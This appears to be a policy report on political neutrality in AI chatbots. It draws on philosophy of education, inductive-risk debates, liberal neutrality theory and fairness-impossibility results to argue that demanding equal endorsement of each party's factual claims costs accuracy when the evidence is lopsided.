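In 1971 Charles Bailey proposed the behavioural criterion, which counts a question as controversial if a number of people disagree about it. An opinion poll is enough to apply it. But Bertucio (2016), in *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion*, points out that it would make the Holocaust a fair subject for classroom debate, because some people deny that it happened. Robert Dearden objected in 1981 that children argue about capital cities and spellings that any reference book would settle, and that a teacher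 who treats every dispute as open encourages them to think that truth is whatever some group believes. Michael Hand, who took up Dearden's case in 2008, added that the criterion misses questions that have no settled answer but cause no disagreement because they are too remote from anyone's concerns.

Under the political criterion, a teacher should leave a moral question open when the public values of a liberal democracy don't imply an answer. Hand rejected this because those values limit what the state may force people to do, whereas a teacher gives information and advice. Anders and Shudak (2016), in *Criteria for Controversy*, add that the criterion's results change with public opinion. Americans once regarded divorce as plainly wrong, then argued about it, and now mostly accept it, so the question would have been closed, then open, then closed again. Hess and Paula McAvoy defend a looser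 version, under which students should practise debating current political questions even if some of the positions are irrational.

Dearden and Hand preferred the epistemic criterion. Dearden defined a question as controversial when people can hold opposing views on it and none of those views is "contrary to reason". Hand's main argument is that education should make students rational. He argued that if a teacher stays neutral whenever people disagree, students will conclude that beliefs should rest on consensus rather than evidence.

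Tillson defends the criterion but thinks Hand's argument for it fails. A mathematics teacher who sets a problem and withholds the answer doesn't lead anyone to think that there is no answer. Tillson's own argument rests on the consequences of being misinformed. He imagines a heavy smoker whose doctors all knew that smoking causes cancer but never told him because he never asked. Tillson argues that when a false belief is dangerous, people who know the truth have a moral duty to pass it on, and that presenting the matter as open breaches that duty. This argument seems to apply to chatbots better than Hand's does, because most users want an answer and are not being trained to reason.

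The serious objection to the epistemic criterion is about who decides what is contrary to reason. Dearden defined reason as the public knowledge, standards and methods of checking that a society has developed so far. Bertucio replies that modern societies share no such standards for moral questions, so the majority or the loudest people decide, and the epistemic criterion reduces to the behavioural one. Dearden himself had conceded that serious people can disagree about whether a matter is controversial at all. But Bertucio grants that Dearden's view is "comparatively unproblematic" on scientific and empirical questions. His objection is therefore much weaker for factual questions than for evaluative ones, which a model can separate out and set aside.

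Some writers use expert opinion to make the criterion workable. Anders and Shudak would call an issue controversial if the authorities in the relevant fields can't agree. Jonathan Zimmerman and Emily Robertson, writing in Kappan in 2017, require both that knowledgeable people disagree and that the public care. By their test, climate policy is controversial, but whether humans are causing warming is not.

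The truth-seeking principle, which Vought repeats in memorandum M-26-04, also uses an epistemic criterion, because it ties uncertainty to "incomplete or contradictory" information, not to political dispute. This criterion makes sense only if "contradictory" describes the evidence taken together, weighted by quality. Researchers commonly call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time. If 100 teams each study a drug with no effect, about five will report a significant effect. Read literally, "contradictory" would therefore describe the information on almost any well-studied question.

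A model also has more choices than the teachers in this debate. Bryan Warnick and Spencer Smith propose "soft-directive" teaching, in which the teacher gives the most reasonable position and the reasons for it, then invites students to consider why it might be wrong. Tillson objects that a teacher who used this tone for everything would sound as sure that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs as that dinosaurs existed. In Brier score terms, the teacher's answers would have no resolution. A model that states probabilities can avoid this problem because it doesn't have to sort questions into open and closed.

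### Eight test cases

The criteria are easiest to compare on particular claims. The public disagrees about all the cases below, and some have answers that are awkward for the right, the left, or both.

| Question | Experts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Have humans caused the recent warming? | Agree: yes | Lopsided |
| Do childhood vaccines cause autism? | Agree: no | Lopsided, most of all for the measles vaccine |
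| Did Joe Biden win the 2020 vote count? | Agree: yes | Lopsided |
| Are approved genetically modified foods riskier to eat than conventional ones? | Largely agree: no | Lopsided |
| Does nuclear power kill more people than coal for the same electricity? | Agree: no | Lopsided |
| Does rent control reduce the supply of rental housing? | Mostly agree: yes | Favours yes; the size depends on the law |
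| Do strict voter identification laws cut turnout by much? | Mostly agree: no | Favours no; small effects remain possible |
| Does a moderate minimum wage reduce employment? | Disagree | Inconclusive |

In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) called human influence on warming "unequivocal". Its best estimate was that people had caused 1.07°C of warming between the late nineteenth century and the 2010s, almost exactly the warming that scientists observed. The upper atmosphere has also cooled while the lower atmosphere has warmed, a pattern that greenhouse gases would cause but a brighter sun would not. Republicans are much more likely than Democrats to reject the conclusion that people caused the warming.

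**Vaccines and autism.** A 2019 Danish study of 657,461 children found that those who had the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine were diagnosed with autism at 0.93 times the rate of those who had not. The 95% confidence interval was 0.85 to 1.02, so the data fit poorly with an increase in risk of 3% or more. A 2025 Danish study of 1.2 million children found no rise in autism with greater exposure to the aluminium in other vaccines. Doubts about vaccines used to be common on parts of the left and are now stronger on the right. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website to call the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", saying that studies had not ruled out a link. No study can rule out an effect of every size, but studies can limit how large an effect is plausible.

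Joe Biden won the 2020 presidential election with 306 electoral votes to Donald Trump's 232. Georgia counted about five million ballots by hand and confirmed the result there. In Maricopa County, Arizona, a review commissioned by Republican state senators found 99 more votes for Biden and 261 fewer for Trump than the official tally. The Associated Press looked for fraud in six disputed states and found fewer than 475 possible cases, while Biden's combined margin in those states was 311,257 votes. Who got more votes is an empirical question, but whether the election was fair is a mixed one, since it also depends on what one thinks of the voting rules that states adopted during the pandemic.

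A National Academies committee reported in 2016 that it found no substantiated evidence that foods from genetically engineered crops were less safe than foods from conventional ones. A year earlier, the Pew Research Center found that 88% of the scientists it surveyed thought genetically modified foods were safe to eat, compared with 37% of the American public. Left-leaning environmental groups led the campaign against these crops, but voters in both parties share their doubts.

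**Nuclear power.** "Is nuclear power safe?" is partly an empirical question and partly a question of values, because it asks how much risk is acceptable. Whether nuclear power is safer than coal is empirical. Our World in Data, a research website, estimates about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity for coal, mostly from air pollution, and 0.03 for nuclear power, including the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. Estimates of Chernobyl's eventual death toll vary widely, but the dispute doesn't change the result. Reactors have generated roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours, so even 60,000 deaths, many times the World Health Organization's projection, would add only 0.6 per terawatt-hour. Opposition to nuclear power has been stronger among Democrats. Critics have a better case on the separate question of what new reactors cost.

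When San Francisco extended rent control to small older apartment buildings in 1994, the affected landlords reduced the rental housing they supplied by 15%, according to a 2019 study by Rebecca Diamond, Tim McQuade and Franklin Qian. Many converted or redeveloped their buildings. Tenants already living in controlled homes benefited and were more likely to stay. The evidence on new construction is more mixed, partly because many laws exempt new buildings. The finding on supply is awkward for the left, but it doesn't settle whether protecting current tenants is worth the loss of rental housing.

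Enrico Cantoni and Vincent Pons compared states with and without strict voter identification laws from 2008 to 2018. They found no significant fall in turnout, overall or among any racial group, and no effect on fraud. These findings are awkward both for Democrats who call the laws mass suppression and for Republicans who call them necessary to prevent fraud. A fall in voting among the few people who lack identification could still be too small to show up in total turnout.

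**The minimum wage.** Whether a moderate minimum wage reduces employment is an open question. Doruk Cengiz and colleagues studied 138 state increases and reported in 2019 that the number of low-wage jobs barely changed over the next five years. David Neumark and Peter Shirley reviewed the American research in 2022 and found that 79% of the estimates indicated job losses. Economists disagree about which states make a fair comparison and which workers to count. Most would expect large losses if the minimum were set high enough, so the answer also depends on what counts as moderate.

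Under the behavioural criterion, a model would treat all eight questions as open. The political criterion does not apply to them, because it covers moral questions. If it were stretched to mean "whatever the government currently accepts", the proper answer on vaccines would have changed in November 2025 without any comparable change in the evidence. The epistemic criterion separates the minimum wage from the first five cases, and supports probable but qualified answers on rent control and voter identification.

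Small changes of wording can move a question from one group to another. It is about as certain as science gets that people have warmed the planet. It is less certain how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually warm it, and the IPCC's likely range is 2.5 to 4°C. A model that hedges on the cause because the amount is uncertain is applying the uncertainty of one question to the other. Whether the evidence is lopsided has to be judged for each precise claim, not for a whole topic such as "climate" or "elections".

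### Inductive risk

The argument so far assumes that people can judge the strength of evidence without relying on their values, which many philosophers of science deny. The best-known argument against it comes from Richard Rudner, in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, he observed, but evidence never proves a hypothesis. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that it is probable enough, and the threshold depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

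A little algebra makes the point exact. Let *p* be the probability that the hypothesis is true, *A* the cost of accepting it if it is false, and *R* the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting has the lower expected cost when (1 − *p*)*A* is less than *pR*, which means when

$$p > \frac{A}{A+R}$$

If wrongly accepting a claim is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, we should accept the claim when it is more than 50% likely to be true. If wrongly accepting it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 99%. We estimate the probability from evidence, but how bad each mistake would be is a judgment about what matters.

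Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, used the same argument to reach the opposite conclusion, that scientists should report the probability of a hypothesis instead of accepting or rejecting it. Suppose a test makes it fairly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. That might be good enough for a vet inoculating pet monkeys but not for a doctor inoculating children, so neither accepting nor rejecting the hypothesis would serve both. If the scientist gives them the probability, each can apply their own threshold. Jeffrey admitted that this looks nothing like ordinary science, in which textbooks state Maxwell's equations without a degree of confidence.

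Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that announcing that the probability is *p* means accepting the hypothesis that it is *p*, which again requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he considered the objection one of the strongest against his view.

Douglas supports Rudner's side with a real case in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*. In a study completed in 1978, researchers gave rats one of three doses of dioxin, a toxic chemical, or none, and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups re-examined the slides and reached different cancer rates. Counting doubtful slides as cancer risks overstating the danger and burdening industry, while leaving them out risks exposing people to a carcinogen. Scientists must make this choice before they have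 any probability to report. They could try to estimate the error it introduces, but Douglas replies that they would then have to decide whether that estimate is reliable enough, which requires another value judgment.

Philosophers still dispute how much this proves. Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, argues that an ideal reasoner who only updates probabilities would not have to make such value judgments. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion for real advisers, who must put their findings in a form policymakers can use. For example, if "very likely" means at least 90% on the IPCC's scale of probability phrases, an author unsure whether the probability is 88% or 92% has to choose a phrase, and may reasonably consider which error would do more harm. Elliott notes that a scientist can always say a chemical "might possibly" cause cancer, but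 a claim that weak is of little use to a regulator, so deciding how much to hedge is also a value judgment.

A chatbot is in much the same position as Jeffrey's scientist. It answers millions of people and mostly can't see what is at stake for them, which is a good reason to give them probabilities and let them decide how much certainty they need. Setting a threshold still requires a value judgment. A tester who counts a claim as settled at 95% has decided how to weigh the risk of wrongly closing a question against the risk of wrongly leaving it open. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) similarly argues that anyone who draws a general conclusion from machine-learning benchmark scores has to weigh the consequences of being wrong in either direction.

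Even so, not every factual question is political. Even Douglas allows that values may play little or no part where the uncertainty is very small. Suppose that value-laden choices about methods can shift the odds on a claim by a factor of ten. If the evidence favours the claim by 2 to 1, the shift can lower its probability from 67% to 17%, and people with different values may reasonably reach opposite conclusions. If the evidence favours it by 10,000 to 1, the same shift lowers the probability only from 99.99% to 99.9%.

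## What neutrality can mean, and whether it is possible

A model can give a confident, well-supported answer to a factual question and still help one political party. Whether it has then failed to be neutral depends on the meaning of "neutral", which the federal rules don't define. Political philosophers have debated for decades whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' religions and ideals of life, and they use the word in at least three ways.

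### Aim, procedure and effect

The philosopher John Rawls separated the three senses in his 1993 book *Political Liberalism*. Adapted to chatbots, they come out roughly as follows:

- **Neutrality of aim:** the developer does not intend the model to favour one political side.
- **Neutrality of procedure:** the model applies the same method to every side's claims, including the same standard of evidence and the same readiness to hedge.
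- **Neutrality of effect:** no side gains on the others from the model's answers.

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether the measles vaccine causes autism, and it replies that the vaccine almost certainly does not. That answer fails neutrality of effect because it helps people who defend childhood vaccination at the expense of people who blame vaccines for autism.

The same answer can pass the other two tests. It is neutral in aim if the developer wanted accurate answers about medicine and gave no thought to whom they would help. A developer who told the model to leave out the vaccine's side effects to help one side would fail this test even if every sentence were true. A tester could check neutrality of procedure by asking about those side effects, since the vaccine does occasionally cause seizures by giving a child a fever. The model is applying the same standard to both sides if it rejects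 the autism claim because large studies found no link and accepts the seizure claim because large studies found one.

Refusing to answer would not clearly be neutral in effect either. Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 parents who ask already believe that vaccines cause autism, and that an accurate answer would reduce this to 200. The accurate answer leaves vaccine sceptics with 100 fewer supporters than they had before, while a refusal leaves them with 100 more than they would have had after an accurate answer. Whether either response counts as neutral therefore depends on which baseline is used.

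*Essays on Neutrality, Perfectionism, and Public Reason Liberalism* (Tahzib, 2019) shows how awkward it is for a state to choose a baseline. If the baseline is equality, a government whose citizens are 60% Christian and 5% Muslim should apparently try to even out the numbers. If the baseline is the present share of each faith, the government protects whatever imbalance its past favouritism created. A chatbot designed to leave people's present beliefs undisturbed would likewise protect the false beliefs that past misinformation created.

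Rawls gave up neutrality of effect as "impracticable", and most philosophers agree with him. Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* follows Kymlicka's *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality* (1989) in arguing that even basic freedoms are not neutral in effect, because dull and unpopular ways of life do worse when people are free to leave them. Liberals do not think the state owes those ways of life compensation.

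Neutrality of aim has the opposite fault, since it counts too many policies as neutral. The philosopher Matthew Kramer imagines a country, Convivia, whose government makes Buddhism the state religion because it expects this to promote civil peace. The officials have no view on whether Buddhism is true or better than other religions. Most people would say this policy isn't neutral, even though the officials' reasons are.

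Patten proposes a third standard, neutrality of treatment, which is close to neutrality of procedure. He asks us to picture a philanthropist with two worthy projects to fund. She could give both the same amount of money, which would be neutral treatment, or give whatever amounts would bring them closest to equal success. A developer has a similar choice. It can have the model research both sides' claims equally hard and judge them equally strictly, or have it agree with both sides equally often.

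All these philosophers were writing about ideals of how to live, which evidence can't settle. They did not ask the state to be neutral about facts. Rawls allowed political arguments to appeal to the conclusions of science "when these are not controversial". Under that rule, officials could cite the finding that vaccines don't cause autism only if "controversial" means disputed among scientists, not among the public.

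### The argument that neutrality is impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no AI system can be politically neutral, by which they mean that it favours no political viewpoint over another. Part of their case comes from Iwasa (2010), in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, an article about states. The argument has four premises:

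1. Every response to a political question takes some position.
2. The centre is a position too, so a model can't become neutral by moving to the middle.
3. Silence favours the stronger side, so a model can't become neutral by declining to answer.
4. Nobody can verify neutrality, because intentions are hidden and effects are uncertain.

A model that says the vaccine doesn't cause autism has taken a position on a factual question about the vaccine. That makes the model partial only if neutrality means never agreeing with anybody. A referee who rules that the ball crossed the line agrees with one team, but we don't call her biased for it.

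Fisher and colleagues also argue that the ideal of neutrality itself rests on values, such as tolerance and civility, that not everyone shares. Iwasa quotes the legal scholar Michael Perry, who held that there is no neutral justification for neutral politics. Patten answers that people are often neutral for reasons that are not themselves neutral. The United States might stay out of a quarrel between Denmark and Norway to keep its friendship with Sweden, and it would still be neutral between the two. Fisher and colleagues concede that neutrality in justifying political principles may be possible for people who accept the values behind it. The executive order requires truthful answers, so federal buyers have already accepted truthfulness, the value that matters most here.

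**The centre.** Iwasa supports this premise with an arithmetic example. If one citizen wants −4 units of something and another wants 6, a government that supplies 1 unit is equally far from both. But if a third citizen wants 1 unit, supplying 1 favours her, and no other amount is equally far from all three. Iwasa adds that the government could approximate neutrality by supplying an amount that nobody wants, such as 1,000, which is 1,004, 994 and 999 units from the three citizens' preferences. This brings the ratios between the distances close to 1, but it widens the gap between the best-served and worst-served citizen from 5 units to 10.

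The arithmetic is a good objection to defining neutrality as equal distance from the parties. That definition also works poorly on factual questions. The midpoint between "the vaccine causes autism" and "it doesn't" is a probability of about 50%, and a model that reports 50% badly misstates the evidence. A model that applies the same method to everybody doesn't need a midpoint, because its answers don't depend on its distance from any party.

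In an example from the philosopher Alan Montefiore, two children ask their father to settle a dispute. If he stays out of it, the older and stronger child wins. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued from this example that neutrality and fairness are different, since the father may be neutral and still unfair to the weaker child.

Raz also discussed a case in which Somalia and Ethiopia are at war and Uruguay could supply something that only one of them lacks. Wojciech Sadurski thought Uruguay would not hinder that country by not sending it, because both countries went to war with reasonable expectations about who would supply them, and neither expected Uruguay to. Iwasa replies that reasonable people can form different expectations from the same facts.

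Sadurski's test counts against treating a chatbot's silence as neutral, because people expect an answer from a product that answers nearly everything else, and a refusal leaves them with whatever they had already heard. The premise therefore seems right about many refusals. It gives a nervous vendor a reason to answer, but it doesn't show that an accurate answer would be biased.

**Verification.** Officials may have several aims at once, and their aims are "not always open to view", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* puts it. This shows at most that we could never be certain a model was neutral, since it could be neutral without anyone being able to verify it. Even that conclusion is too strong. Kramer, whom Tahzib defends on this point, says that finding the intention behind a law is "not an exercise in mind-reading". Courts infer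 it from the law's wording, officials' public statements and the circumstances. An agency can similarly infer a developer's intentions from its system prompts and its instructions to raters. Researchers can estimate effects by showing people different answers and asking what they believe afterwards, as Myers and colleagues did with a mock news page about climate scientists. Testers can check procedure by comparing answers, without knowing anyone's motives.

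Fisher and colleagues add the technical argument that training data and human raters carry biases, often unintended ones, and that a model's answers vary at random, so a model that is neutral on average can still slant a particular reply. This is true, but it means that neutrality will be imperfect in the same way as accuracy, and unintended bias does not breach neutrality of aim.

### Neutrality by degrees

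Raz wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and Fisher and colleagues base the constructive half of their paper on that remark. Iwasa takes Raz to deny, in the same book, that a state can even approximate neutrality. The two readings are compatible if they concern different comparisons. Suppose, to use Patten's example, that a government taxes the goods one group needs at 15% and the goods a rival group needs at 25%. Cutting the higher rate to 16% would clearly make the tax more neutral. It is much harder to say whether the government as a whole would then be more neutral, because people disagree about the baseline and about how much taxes matter compared with schools or holidays. Likewise, a tester can find that a model treats matched questions more even-handedly than before without having a measure of its overall neutrality.

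Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, propose keeping all the conflicting senses of neutrality and measuring each one. They compare neutrality with fairness in algorithms, where three common definitions can't all hold exactly unless the algorithm predicts perfectly or the groups have the same underlying rates. Researchers who allowed small departures from perfect fairness found many models that came close on every definition. Accuracy and neutrality of effect may likewise both be nearly attainable if each side is right about equally often, but the more lopsided the evidence is, the more of one must be given up to get the other.

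### Eight approximations

Fisher and colleagues describe eight ways to approximate neutrality. Four apply to a single answer, three to a system's behaviour across many answers, and one to the whole market. They rate each for usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the control it leaves to users, but not for accuracy. The last column below gives this report's judgment of whether each would suit an honest answer to a factual question.

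| Approximation | What it involves | Suits an honest factual answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | No, it withholds the answer |
| Avoidance | The model gives related information but no direct answer | No, it withholds the answer |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable viewpoints | Only if it also gives the strength of the evidence for each |
| Output transparency | The model labels the bias in its answer | Yes, for any value judgments in the answer |
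| Uniform neutrality | The model answers consistently across users and political topics | Yes, if the standard of evidence is what stays the same |
| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors the user's own bias | No, the answer would change with the user |
| System transparency | The developer documents the system's biases and their sources | Yes |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among systems with different biases | No, a single answer can't use it |

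Refusal and avoidance achieve neutrality by withholding information. Fisher and colleagues rate both as fair and safe. However, they warn that refusal can keep a minority group from learning its rights, and that a model that refuses only one side's questions is biased as a system. Avoidance can also mislead users. If a user asks what share of the budget should go to schools, a model might reply that the current share is 30%, and the user could take that as an endorsement of 30%. On a factual question, a user could take an evasive reply to mean that nobody knows the answer.

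Reasonable pluralism suits questions of value well. Fisher and colleagues define it formally as a set of *m* viewpoints:

$$M(x) = \{y_1, y_2, \ldots, y_m\}$$

Here *x* is the question and *M(x)* is the model's output. The definition does not include how probable each viewpoint is, so an answer that presents "vaccines cause autism" alongside "vaccines don't cause autism" could satisfy it if both counted as reasonable. Fisher and colleagues recognise this danger and call it "both-sidesism". A model can avoid it by stating a probability for each view, or by omitting views that the evidence has ruled out.

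Uniform neutrality is the closest of the eight to neutrality of procedure. If *K* and *L* are two sets of background information about a user, such as living in a conservative or a liberal state, then the model should satisfy

$$M(x \mid K) \approx M(x \mid L)$$

A model that is always accurate would meet the standard of giving every user the same answer to a factual question, because the evidence on vaccines doesn't depend on where the user lives. A model that told everyone the same falsehood would also meet it, so passing is not evidence of accuracy. Fisher and colleagues also want the model to express similar sentiment when users ask how it feels about Donald Trump and about Barack Obama. That is reasonable for feelings, but the two presidents did different things, so factual questions about them will often have different answers.

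Both forms of transparency are compatible with honesty, but a developer who labels an accurate statement about vaccines as biased because one side dislikes it makes the answer less truthful.

Neutrality through diversity works worst for factual questions. Its formal definition requires different systems' answers to vary by more than some threshold. If the evidence strongly supports one answer, the systems on the market can meet that requirement only if some of them give poor answers.

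Fisher and colleagues also sketch a decision tree for choosing among the approximations. They say it works well for "Where can I vote?" but has trouble with "Is climate change caused by human activity?", which they call a nuanced query. The climate question is politically nuanced, but the evidence settles it about as firmly as it settles where someone can vote, so a tree that sorted questions by evidence would group the two together.

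They tested the framework on several models that are now old, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. GPT-4o matched their preferred behaviour best, answering 88.6% of the voting questions directly. GPT-4o also classified all the answers, including its own, and when two people checked small samples, the agreement rate was 75%. Most of the other questions concerned rights, opinions or harmful requests, so the results are weak evidence of how the models handle a disputed fact when the evidence is lopsided.

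### What "intentionally encode" requires

The executive order forbids developers to "intentionally encode" partisan or ideological judgments, so it is a rule about aim. Its scope depends on what the developer has to intend. Suppose a company has its chatbot praise one party because most of its customers vote for that party. The company wants money and may not care who wins elections, but it put the praise in deliberately, and the order makes no exception for commercial motives. Kramer reasons similarly about Convivia, where the government sought a neutral end but deliberately favoured one religion as the means.

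Tahzib objects that Kramer treats every effect of a deliberate act as intended. A state could require prayers in schools for the sake of social stability without intending to benefit religion. Whatever one thinks of that example, the distinction between intended and foreseen effects protects developers who train models to be accurate. They can foresee that a correct answer about vaccines will please one party and annoy another without intending either effect. If foreseen benefits counted as intended, the rule about aims would become a rule about effects, and no developer could knowingly train a model to report a finding that one party disliked without breaking it.

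A test of outputs alone can produce the same result. The tester sees what the model wrote, but not why the developer trained it that way or what standard of evidence it applied. If she scores the answers by how often they agree with each side, she is imposing neutrality of effect, using agreement as a proxy for political gain. The accurate answer about vaccines then counts against the model even if the developer had no political motive. GSA's October clause lets the government test outputs for "unsolicited ideological content", and a tester who took agreement with one party as a sign of ideology would be applying neutrality of effect even though the clause doesn't mention it. She could get much closer to testing procedure by comparing how the model responds to equally well-supported claims from each side, but to match the claims she needs an independent judgment of the evidence, which she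 can't get from the outputs.

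## Why equal endorsement costs accuracy when the evidence is lopsided

Equal endorsement is the condition that a model affirm each political side's claims at the same rate. Any test that marks a model down for agreeing with one party more often than the other relies on this condition. To check it, a tester needs a list of factual claims, each with a political coding that links the claim to the side that asserts it or gains from it. She might code "the measles vaccine causes autism" to the right and "approved genetically modified foods are dangerous to eat" to the left. If one side's claims on the list are true more often than the other's, a model can meet the condition only by getting some of the claims wrong.

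### The cost in errors

The conflict follows from three premises:

1. On the tester's list, a larger share of side A's claims than of side B's claims is true.
2. A model that makes no errors affirms all the true claims on the list and none of the false ones.
3. Equal endorsement requires a model to affirm the same share of each side's claims.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that an error-free model affirms a larger share of A's claims than of B's. Premise 3 rules that out, so any model that satisfies equal endorsement on this list makes errors.

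To see how many, suppose the list has 100 claims from each side, and 70 of A's and 50 of B's are true. A perfect model affirms 70 and 50. Now suppose a model affirms *k* claims from each side. If *k* is above 70, the model has affirmed at least *k* − 70 of A's false claims, and if *k* is below 70, it has rejected at least 70 − *k* of A's true ones. The same reasoning applies to B with 50 in place of 70, so

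$$\text{errors} \ge |k-70| + |k-50| \ge 20$$

A model can make the minimum of 20 errors with any *k* from 50 to 70. At 50 it rejects 20 of A's true claims, at 70 it affirms 20 of B's false ones, and in between it does some of each, so all 20 errors favor B.

*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves the general result for programs that answer yes or no about cases from two groups. If a program answers yes at the same rate for both groups, its error rates on the two groups add up to at least the difference between the shares of cases in each group where yes is correct. In the example that difference is 20 percentage points, so the model must get at least 10% of one side's claims wrong. A better model can't avoid this, because the proof assumes nothing about how the program works. If the tester lets the two rates differ by five points, the minimum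 falls only from 20 errors to 15.

Equal endorsement reduces accuracy more when the sides contradict each other directly. If each of B's claims is the denial of one of A's, and A is right on 70 of the 100 questions, only 30 of B's claims are true. Equal endorsement then forces at least 40 errors.

Equal accuracy, unlike equal endorsement, requires a model's errors to be as frequent and as large on one side's claims as on the other's. A perfect model meets this condition because it makes no errors. But suppose a model affirms 60 claims from each side, and its only errors are rejecting ten of A's true claims and affirming ten of B's false ones. It can pass on both equal endorsement and equal accuracy, even though all its errors help B. A tester who counts errors should also check which side they help.

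A model that gives probabilities can satisfy an equal endorsement requirement by hedging instead of making outright errors. Suppose a model knows all 200 answers but must give both sides' claims the same average probability. Its Brier score is best if it assigns 83% to each of A's 70 true claims and 17% to each of B's 50 false claims, and stays certain about the rest. Both averages are then 58%. The Brier score rises from 0 to only 0.017, compared with 0.10 for 20 outright errors. The model also still puts every true claim above 50% and every false one below.

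This kind of hedging always spoils calibration. A calibrated model gives each side's claims an average probability equal to the share that are true, which is 70% for A and 50% for B, so its averages can't be equal, however much or little information it has. Where the evidence leaves every claim on both sides near 50%, an honest model's averages are nearly equal anyway, and equal endorsement reduces accuracy very little. The loss of accuracy comes from evidence that favours one side's claims more often than the other's.

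### Models that make mistakes

Every real model makes mistakes, and even a demand for equal mistakes is ambiguous. This problem arose in a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, which made the score, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both findings could be right. In the Florida data that ProPublica used, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white ones reoffended. When those rates differ, an imperfect score that is equally reliable for both groups must make errors at different rates for each group.

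Her result carries over to political claims. Suppose that on both sides 90% of the claims a model affirms are true, and that it misses 10% of the true claims. This looks like perfectly equal treatment, but with the same list as before it gives these results:

| | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 70 | 50 |
| False claims | 30 | 50 |
| True claims affirmed | 63 | 45 |
| False claims affirmed | 7 | 5 |
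| Share of affirmed claims that are true | 90% | 90% |
| Share of true claims missed | 10% | 10% |
| Share of false claims affirmed | 23% | 10% |

The model affirms one false claim for every nine true ones on both sides. Because A has more true claims, the model affirms more of A's claims overall, and so more false ones, seven against five. A also has fewer false claims for those errors to come from, 30 against 50. Chouldechova's formula combines the two effects. Write *s* for the share of a side's claims that are true, *v* for the share of affirmed claims that are true and *m* for the share of true claims missed. The share of false claims affirmed is then

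$$\frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{1-v}{v}\times(1-m)$$

When *v* and *m* are the same on both sides, the results can match only if *s* is also the same or the model never affirms a false claim.

Supporters of either side could use these figures to allege bias. B's supporters could point out that the model affirms A's false claims at more than twice the rate it affirms theirs. A's supporters could point out that the model gets 14 of their claims wrong (seven true ones missed and seven false ones affirmed) and only ten of B's. Both complaints are arithmetically correct, but neither is evidence that anyone slanted the model.

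A similar limit applies to models that output probabilities. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that three conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal shares of true cases or the predictions are perfect. The conditions are calibration within each group, the same average probability for true cases in both groups, and the same average probability for false cases in both groups.

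The example shows why. Let *x* be the average probability for true claims and *z* the average for false claims, the same on both sides. Calibration then requires

$$0.7x + 0.3z = 0.7 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.5x + 0.5z = 0.5$$

The only solution is *x* = 1 and *z* = 0, which means the model is certain and right about everything. Relaxing the conditions slightly doesn't help much, since Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a method can nearly meet all three only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the shares are nearly equal.

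An imperfect model can still be equally accurate on both sides. Suppose a calibrated model gives every claim either a 90% or a 10% probability of being true. On A's side it would give 90% to 75 claims and 10% to 25, and on B's side it would give each to 50. Its Brier score is 0.09 on both sides, so its errors are equally large on average. But it gives A's false claims an average probability of 30% and B's only 18%, so B's supporters could still complain that it treats A's false claims more favorably. A tester needs to decide which measure should be equal before she sees the results, or critics will be able to pick whichever one makes the model look biased.

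Chouldechova notes that equal rates across groups suit decisions such as hiring and university admissions, where the law or an institution may want to give places to different groups in equal proportion, but finds them hard to justify for predicting crime. Equal endorsement of each party's factual claims is at least as hard to justify, because no party is entitled to a share of the true claims.

### Unequal results from one rule

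The closest real evidence comes from social media, where a platform can apply one rule to everybody and still penalise one party's supporters more. Mohsen Mosleh, David Rand and colleagues studied Twitter suspensions in a 2024 *Nature* article. According to MIT Sloan's press release on the study, *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024), they sampled 9,000 people who had posted about the American election in October 2020. Half had shared a hashtag supporting Donald Trump, and half one supporting Joe Biden. Nine months later, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

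The researchers then compared what the two groups had posted before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers and politically balanced groups of laypeople separately rated the trustworthiness of 60 news sites. By either set of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. MIT Sloan reports that the difference persisted even when Republican laypeople did the rating. A rule against sharing unreliable news would therefore have led to more suspensions of Trump supporters even if nobody at Twitter had considered their politics.

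This doesn't show that Twitter's actual decisions were neutral, and the researchers say the unequal suspensions are not evidence either way. The people they sampled were unusually active in politics, so the result may not hold for conservatives and liberals in general. Links are also a rough measure of accuracy, since an unreliable site can publish a true story.

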